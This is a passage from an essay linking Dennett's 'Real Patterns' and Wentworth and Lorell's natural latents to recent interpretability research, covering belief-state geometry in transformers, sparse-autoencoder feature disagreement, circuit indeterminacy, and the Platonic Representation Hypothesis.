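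A coin of unknown bias gives a numerical example. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Anyone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them. Redundancy also holds approximately, because either batch alone reveals the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error, for a nearly fair coin). With one flip in each batch, redundancy would fail, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias.

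Even with 1,000 flips the fit is imperfect, because Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits and no batch can determine every digit of the bias. Rounding the bias helps with one condition at the expense of the other. The batches are still related through the dropped digits if we round coarsely, but if we round finely, we can no longer work out the rounded value from a single batch.

A natural latent that can take more than one value is also a real pattern in Dennett's sense, provided there are enough data for it to save more bits than it takes to describe. Each part contains the latent, so recording the parts separately records it twice. Recording it once saves the bits used for the second copy. In the exact case with two parts, the latent is all the information they share, so no joint description can save more.

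Natural latents don't always exist, whereas Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states do for any process of the kind they study. A causal state only has to be readable from the past, but a natural latent between past and future has to be readable from either one. In the source that never prints two black dots in a row, the causal state is the color of the last dot. If the next dot is white, the last one could have been either color, so the future doesn't always reveal the state. This source has a unique best predictor but no natural latent between its past and future.

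### The 2025 theorem

The main result rests on a short argument. Suppose M makes two parts independent, and we can read L off either part. Fix the value of M. The parts are now independent, so what we read off one is independent of what we read off the other. Yet the two readings always agree, because both are L. So for any value l,

P(L = l | M) = P(both readings are l | M) = P(L = l | M)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Once we know M, then, L has just one possible value.

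Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same world with different latents. They assume that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, give the same probabilities to everything those parts might do, and each use a latent that mediates between the parts. Alice can then be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

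The "if" half follows from the argument above. For the "only if" half, Bob could use a complete record of the first part as his latent. This meets the conditions because someone who has that record can learn nothing more about the second part from the first. Alice's latent must then be readable from the first part alone. Bob could instead have recorded the second part, so her latent must also be readable from the second part alone.

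The theorem also covers approximate cases. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, M is the bias of the coin, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and L is whether the first 1,000 flips came up mostly heads. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about L on average, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. L isn't itself a natural latent, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time.

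The proof also shows that the theorem doesn't require Bob to have any concept of temperature. If he keeps a bit map of one chunk of gas, that record determines the temperature. The theorem guarantees that a translation into Alice's terms exists, but not that she can find it or that Bob thinks in similar terms. Wentworth said on the AXRP podcast that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out.

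So convergence needs a further argument, and Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal one. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited room for information should tend to use it. This is plausible when the limit is just tight enough. A system with less room, like the gambler with two lamps and one bit of memory, would have to drop some of the natural latent too, and the theorem doesn't determine which part.

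The theorem doesn't resolve Dennett's indeterminacy either. Wentworth and Lorell present their work as a response to Quine's problem, in which two models make the same predictions but have different internal structures. Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella, so the theorem, which requires the agents' predictions to agree, doesn't apply to them.

### Bar code by rows

Dennett's frames can illustrate how the two tests differ. In frame B, which has 10% noise, the ten rows can serve as the parts. If an observer knows that bars and gaps are ten dots wide, but not where in the twenty-dot cycle the rows begin, that starting point is very nearly a natural latent. The best guess from a single row is wrong only about once in 500 times, and once the starting point is known, the only remaining variation is noise that is independent from row to row. At 25% noise, the level in frames A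 and C, the best guess from a single row is wrong about one time in ten.

Describing frame B as a bar code saves 478 bits, but most of the saving comes from regularity within each row. Only about 39 bits come from writing the starting point once instead of ten times. A pattern can therefore do very well on Dennett's test even when its parts share little information.

In the example of the two gamblers, suppose the extra order Brown found is the same in every row, so that all the rows copy one template and Jones's errors keep falling in the same columns. The rows are then still related after we know where the bars begin, so Jones's pattern fails mediation. Brown's template passes, but only roughly. He still gets 5% of the dots wrong, so a template read from a single row would have four or five wrong entries. Grouping the rows into a top five and a bottom five, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend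 for dice, reduces these errors, because a majority vote among five rows gets a given column wrong only about once in 900 tries.

If the order Brown has found is instead specific to each row, it gives no information about the other rows. The starting point of the bars is then enough to satisfy the mediation condition, and Jones's simpler pattern is the natural latent.

Dennett counts both gamblers' patterns as real, whereas the redundancy test selects only one. It selects the information the rows share, so the result depends on treating rows as the parts. If columns are the parts instead, the ten dots in a column show whether it is inside a bar but not where the bars begin, so the starting point fails the test in the same frame. McAllister's complaint about arbitrary cutoffs also applies to the choice of parts.

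Wentworth answers that physics gives us a reason to divide the world into local regions, because things interact with what is near them. That premise is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and physicists don't always divide systems this way. They often describe a set of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from that center, and each of these quantities depends on the positions of all the particles.

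Another problem is that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts, as Wentworth acknowledges. An atom in a dog could just as well be in a cat, so you can't tell that the animal is a dog from any one atom, or from most small pieces without DNA. Wentworth has been looking for a weaker condition. Beliefs look more like dogs than like temperature here, since you can seldom tell what someone believes from a single remark or gesture.

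### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Martín Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, recounts a conversation in which he challenged Wentworth on the gas example. Soto argued that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale things, and that a creature that cared only about the position of one particular atom would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that such a creature would have no better information to use than the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Collisions amplify the smallest error in measuring the atoms, so after a while an earlier measurement of the gas predicts that atom's position no better than those three quantities do. Soto objected that pressure doesn't help predict the atom's position anyway. He is right about that, so the creature could ignore pressure. But it couldn't replace pressure with another summary that predicted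 the position better. In this example, an observer's goals can lead it to discard more information, but they can't make other information survive the collisions.

The reply assumes imprecise measurements. Wentworth accepts that observers with different senses might end up with different abstractions, but he expects the differences to shrink as minds become more capable. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. He compares a generally intelligent agent to a game player who finds out the winning condition only near the end. Such a player benefits from learning many abstractions early and picking up others when they turn out to matter.

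Soto also applied the point to agency. He wrote that whether something is an agent depends on whether the observer finds it useful to treat it as one, and he named Dennett's intentional stance as the right answer. One reader objected that this leaves out the question of what about the world makes the stance work so well. Dennett's 1991 paper tries to answer that question.

Even a gas has more than one good summary, depending on the time interval. Over a short interval, currents and sound waves help to predict what comes next, while over a long one only conserved quantities such as energy do. In Wentworth and Lorell's account of systems that change at random, the latent is whatever stays the same over a chosen number of steps, so a different number can give a different latent. The summary can also depend on direction. In the AXRP interview, the host imagined a house with antennas pointing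 in two directions, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different abstractions would hold in each direction. But once we specify the interval and the direction, which information gets through is a fact about the gas or the house.

*Abstractions are not Natural* offers a counterexample to the hypothesis. Two programs play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, which they can turn black or white. Both see the whole grid and must be short. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. The programs differ only in their goals, but the first will probably develop a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim."

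This is a good objection to the claim that all useful abstractions are natural, but not to natural latents. Each game starts from a random grid, so if the pixels are independent, no part of the starting grid carries information about any other. Any shared structure then has to come from the programs' goals, because the game's world has none for them to discover, which is true of few real environments.

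A commenter on the essay defends a bolder version of the hypothesis, in which minds with different goals and senses should still converge on the same abstractions, as long as their environment rewards general ability and they acquire it. The commenter adds that failure to converge would be a classic way to falsify the hypothesis. The conditions about ability weaken that test, because a defender can always say that the minds weren't capable enough.

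The reply also predicts that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set, and that a less capable agent typically uses some of them. On this view, Dennett's insect-eating bird and his anteater use different abstractions from the same set. An agent might have the concept of a tree or lack it, but it shouldn't have a slightly different version of it. If researchers found minds whose concepts varied continuously, that would count against the hypothesis, even if none of the minds was very capable.

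## Are the patterns found inside neural networks real? Interpretability up to 2026

Looking inside two minds can help show whether they share a concept, and artificial neural networks are much easier to look inside than brains. Interpretability researchers can read every number in a network, rerun it on any input, and change one number to see what happens. Their work has revived the dispute between Dennett and Fodor. The question is whether, if a chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France, some structure inside it must stand for that belief, as Fodor required of brains, or whether it is enough, as Dennett argued, that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does.

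### What would count as a model's belief?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks researchers to build a "thought log," a running list of what an AI system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win. We would learn much less from a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to.

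Chalmers groups Dennett with Quine and Davidson as philosophers who interpret people from their behavior, and says this approach has lost favor to ones that also use facts about what is inside. He cites Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* but not "Real Patterns." The grouping is a little unfair, because Dennett does require a mechanism and only doubts that it must mirror the beliefs. Chalmers doesn't side with Fodor either, because he thinks a network can have beliefs without an inner language. He and Dennett disagree mostly about what counts as evidence.

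One kind of evidence is that an internal state carries information, meaning that it reliably occurs together with something in the world. Another is that the system uses the state, so that changing it changes what the system does. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment that found both kinds. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are small programs that extract a fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes identified whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers altered the numbers so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece.

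In another of his examples, researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't continue the words "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The edit certainly changed a structure inside the model, but we hesitate to call the result a belief because the behavior is too inconsistent. This supports Dennett's view, since finding a structure doesn't establish that the model has a belief unless the structure supports the right pattern of behavior.

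Other philosophers ask whether such models understand anything. The 2026 volume on real patterns also covers the possibility that they do, according to the University of Arizona interview with Millhouse. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from inside language models make it hard to maintain that the models merely imitate text. They add that the findings show this only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

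### Belief states in a small transformer

Nobody knows in advance what structure to expect in a real language model. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* by generating their own data. They took their predictions from computational mechanics and cite Shalizi and Crutchfield, but not Dennett.

They explain the idea with a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who has just started watching doesn't know where the source is in its cycle. After seeing a single 0, the observer should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit. If the next digit is also 0, the observer knows the position for certain, because two zeros in a row occur only when a random 0 comes just before the fixed one. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer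 would hold at a given moment.

Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next digit but different probabilities for later ones. Whether the newcomer has seen only 01 or only 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second.

In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on a source with three hidden states. The theory predicts that the belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from 64 numbers inside the network to the three probabilities that make up a belief state. The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, and it reproduced the fractal. It still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the cases and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which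 belief state went with which input, the same method put every point in the center of the triangle. So by Millhouse's criterion, the map is not an overcomplicated interpretation.

A second source had 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next symbol. The network still distinguished between those states, even though it was trained only to predict the next symbol. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

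Two follow-ups came out of a research sprint in June 2024. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicted the second source perfectly, yet its belief states didn't have the linear arrangement. So a network can predict well without that arrangement, although training seems to favor it.

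The sources in these experiments were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the belief states would need more dimensions than the network has, so a model could hold them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also showed that the network contains information about the belief states, but did not test whether it uses that information. Li and colleagues did test this for the Othello board, by altering the network's representation of the board and checking whether its predictions changed.

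### Counting the bits

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list. Chalmers describes one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, with 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge constantly.

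*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) scores such features the way Dennett scored his frames, by the number of bits it takes to send the data. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender must also transmit the list of features, but only once, so it adds little to the total when there is a lot of data.

The paper's example is the small language model GPT-2, whose internal state for each token (a word or piece of a word) consists of 768 numbers. The bit map sends every number at 7 bits each, which takes 5,376 bits. An autoencoder with 25,000 features has about 65 active at once. Each active feature needs 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 to identify it, so describing all of them takes 1,405 bits. At the other extreme, every possible 128-token text could have its own feature. The paper calculates that this would take 13,993 bits,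 but it multiplies two quantities that its own formula adds. The correct figure is about 2,006, so the autoencoder's description is still shorter, but by much less than the paper suggests.

The features also give only an approximate copy, which misses 7% of the variance, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. Sending corrections too would make the copy exact. If the errors are spread evenly over the 768 numbers, each correction takes about 1.9 bits less than the number it corrects, which saves some 1,470 bits in total. But sending the features takes 1,405 bits, so on this rough estimate they hardly compress the exact data at all. Like Jones's bar code, they are useful because they describe the data approximately in few bits.

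A test on handwritten digits gives better evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared equally accurate autoencoders. Those with very few active features had learned shapes close to whole digits, while those with many had learned small fragments. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description fell in between and had learned pen strokes without being told about them. This is an easy case, though, because people write digits with strokes.

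Counting bits can also show when a combination of properties should have its own feature. Suppose two properties each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. Adding a feature for the pair reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a researcher minimizing active features would add it. But it lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If the two properties occurred together in 8% of inputs, the extra feature would shorten the description to 0.69 bits.

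An autoencoder describes a network's activity, whereas Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe its weights, the numbers that training sets. They split the weights into components that add up to the original network, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. As a stand-in for counting bits, they measure simplicity by rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a component's weights involve. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors, even when one mechanism ran through several layers. They had not yet made it work on larger models.

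*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this work to language models and groups their components by description length. The method balances the length of the description needed to explain a model's output on one input against the length needed to specify which groups the model uses across a whole dataset. The researcher sets this balance, so the best grouping depends partly on what the researcher wants to understand, just as the choice between Jones's pattern and Brown's depends on the bettor.

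### One network, many explanations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If each network contained only one explanation, repeated searches should find the same one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with its best match in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two features pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They found that 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained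 on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical run did not appear in any other run.

Many of the unmatched features made sense. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

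This resembles Dennett's indeterminacy but differs from it because the lists need not conflict. The Supreme Court pattern may be present even if a run has no feature for it, since the network may contain more real patterns than one list can hold. Some of the disagreement also comes from the tools. Longer training increased the overlap, and so did an older autoencoder design. Paulo and Belrose also cite Luke Marks and colleagues, who got better autoencoders by training two together and pushing them to agree. However, larger autoencoders agreed less, and the title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) indicates that adding more data helps less and less.

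A smaller network allows a more thorough search. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own, and 85 did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

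They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To check a match, they copied a neuron's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and saw whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

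These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Many differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs it never receives, and merging those leaves six. The six differ in where they divide a neuron's activity into 0 and 1. Each hidden neuron's activity falls into three bands, so an interpretation that allows only 0 and 1 has to group the middle band with the top or the bottom. In the first layer, the bands track how many of the inputs are 1, so interpreting those neurons as a count from 0 to 2 would avoid the choice. Much of the variety therefore comes from requiring interpretations to use logic gates.

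Even so, four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR in that same network passed the copying test. All four give the same outputs, so this is closer to Quine's problem than to Dennett's indeterminacy. Méloux and colleagues compare it to two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Any of the four formulas will do for predicting and controlling the network. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs, as Fodor would, needs a stricter test, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states.

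Neither they nor Paulo and Belrose cite Dennett, so the likeness to his view is a resemblance, with no sign of influence.

### Do different networks agree?

Two autoencoders describe one network, but Wentworth's hypothesis is about different minds. The best-known evidence on that comes from a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formally states the idea as the claim that all observations come from one underlying space and every learning method recovers that space up to some transformation. The strength of this claim depends on which transformations it allows. If it allows any transformation, any two networks that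 keep their inputs distinct will match.

The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbors. For a photograph in a captioned set, researchers find the photographs that a vision model places closest to it and the captions that a language model places closest to its caption, then count how many of those captions belong to those photographs. The overlap grows as models improve. However, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only on this measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

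Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked how much of the agreement arises by chance. Larger models can get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. For example, if one compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and keeps the best score, models with more layers have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, one can shuffle the items so that nothing really corresponds and measure the resulting score. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes, after this correction the trend toward greater agreement largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall shape of two representations, including how far apart items are, but survived for measures that compare which items are nearest neighbors.

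This is real convergence, though weaker than originally claimed. It also doesn't amount to a natural latent, since two models can represent the same items as neighbors without sharing any particular variable.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and that even a genuine correlation can't settle what a state represents. Philosophers call the second difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, correlation can't settle whether it represents horses, or horses and badly lit cows. Shuffling deals with correlations that arise by chance, so the agreement about neighbors survives the first objection, but shuffling doesn't address the second. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in actual tasks.

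The training data raise a more serious doubt. Vision models learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take, and language models from text that people chose to write. The models may agree because people photograph and write about the same things. The agreement would then be evidence about human interests, and much less about what a mind with other interests would find. A defender can answer that the world shaped people's interests, but current comparisons can't separate the two explanations. A better test would change how the data are selected from the same world, for instance by comparing a model trained on people's photographs with one trained on footage from cameras placed at random.

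The belief-state experiments avoid this problem because simple programs generated the data. Transformers and recurrent networks still learned the same geometry. But both kinds of network had the same task and saw every symbol, so the experiments don't show whether minds with different tasks, like Dennett's bird and anteater, would find the same patterns.
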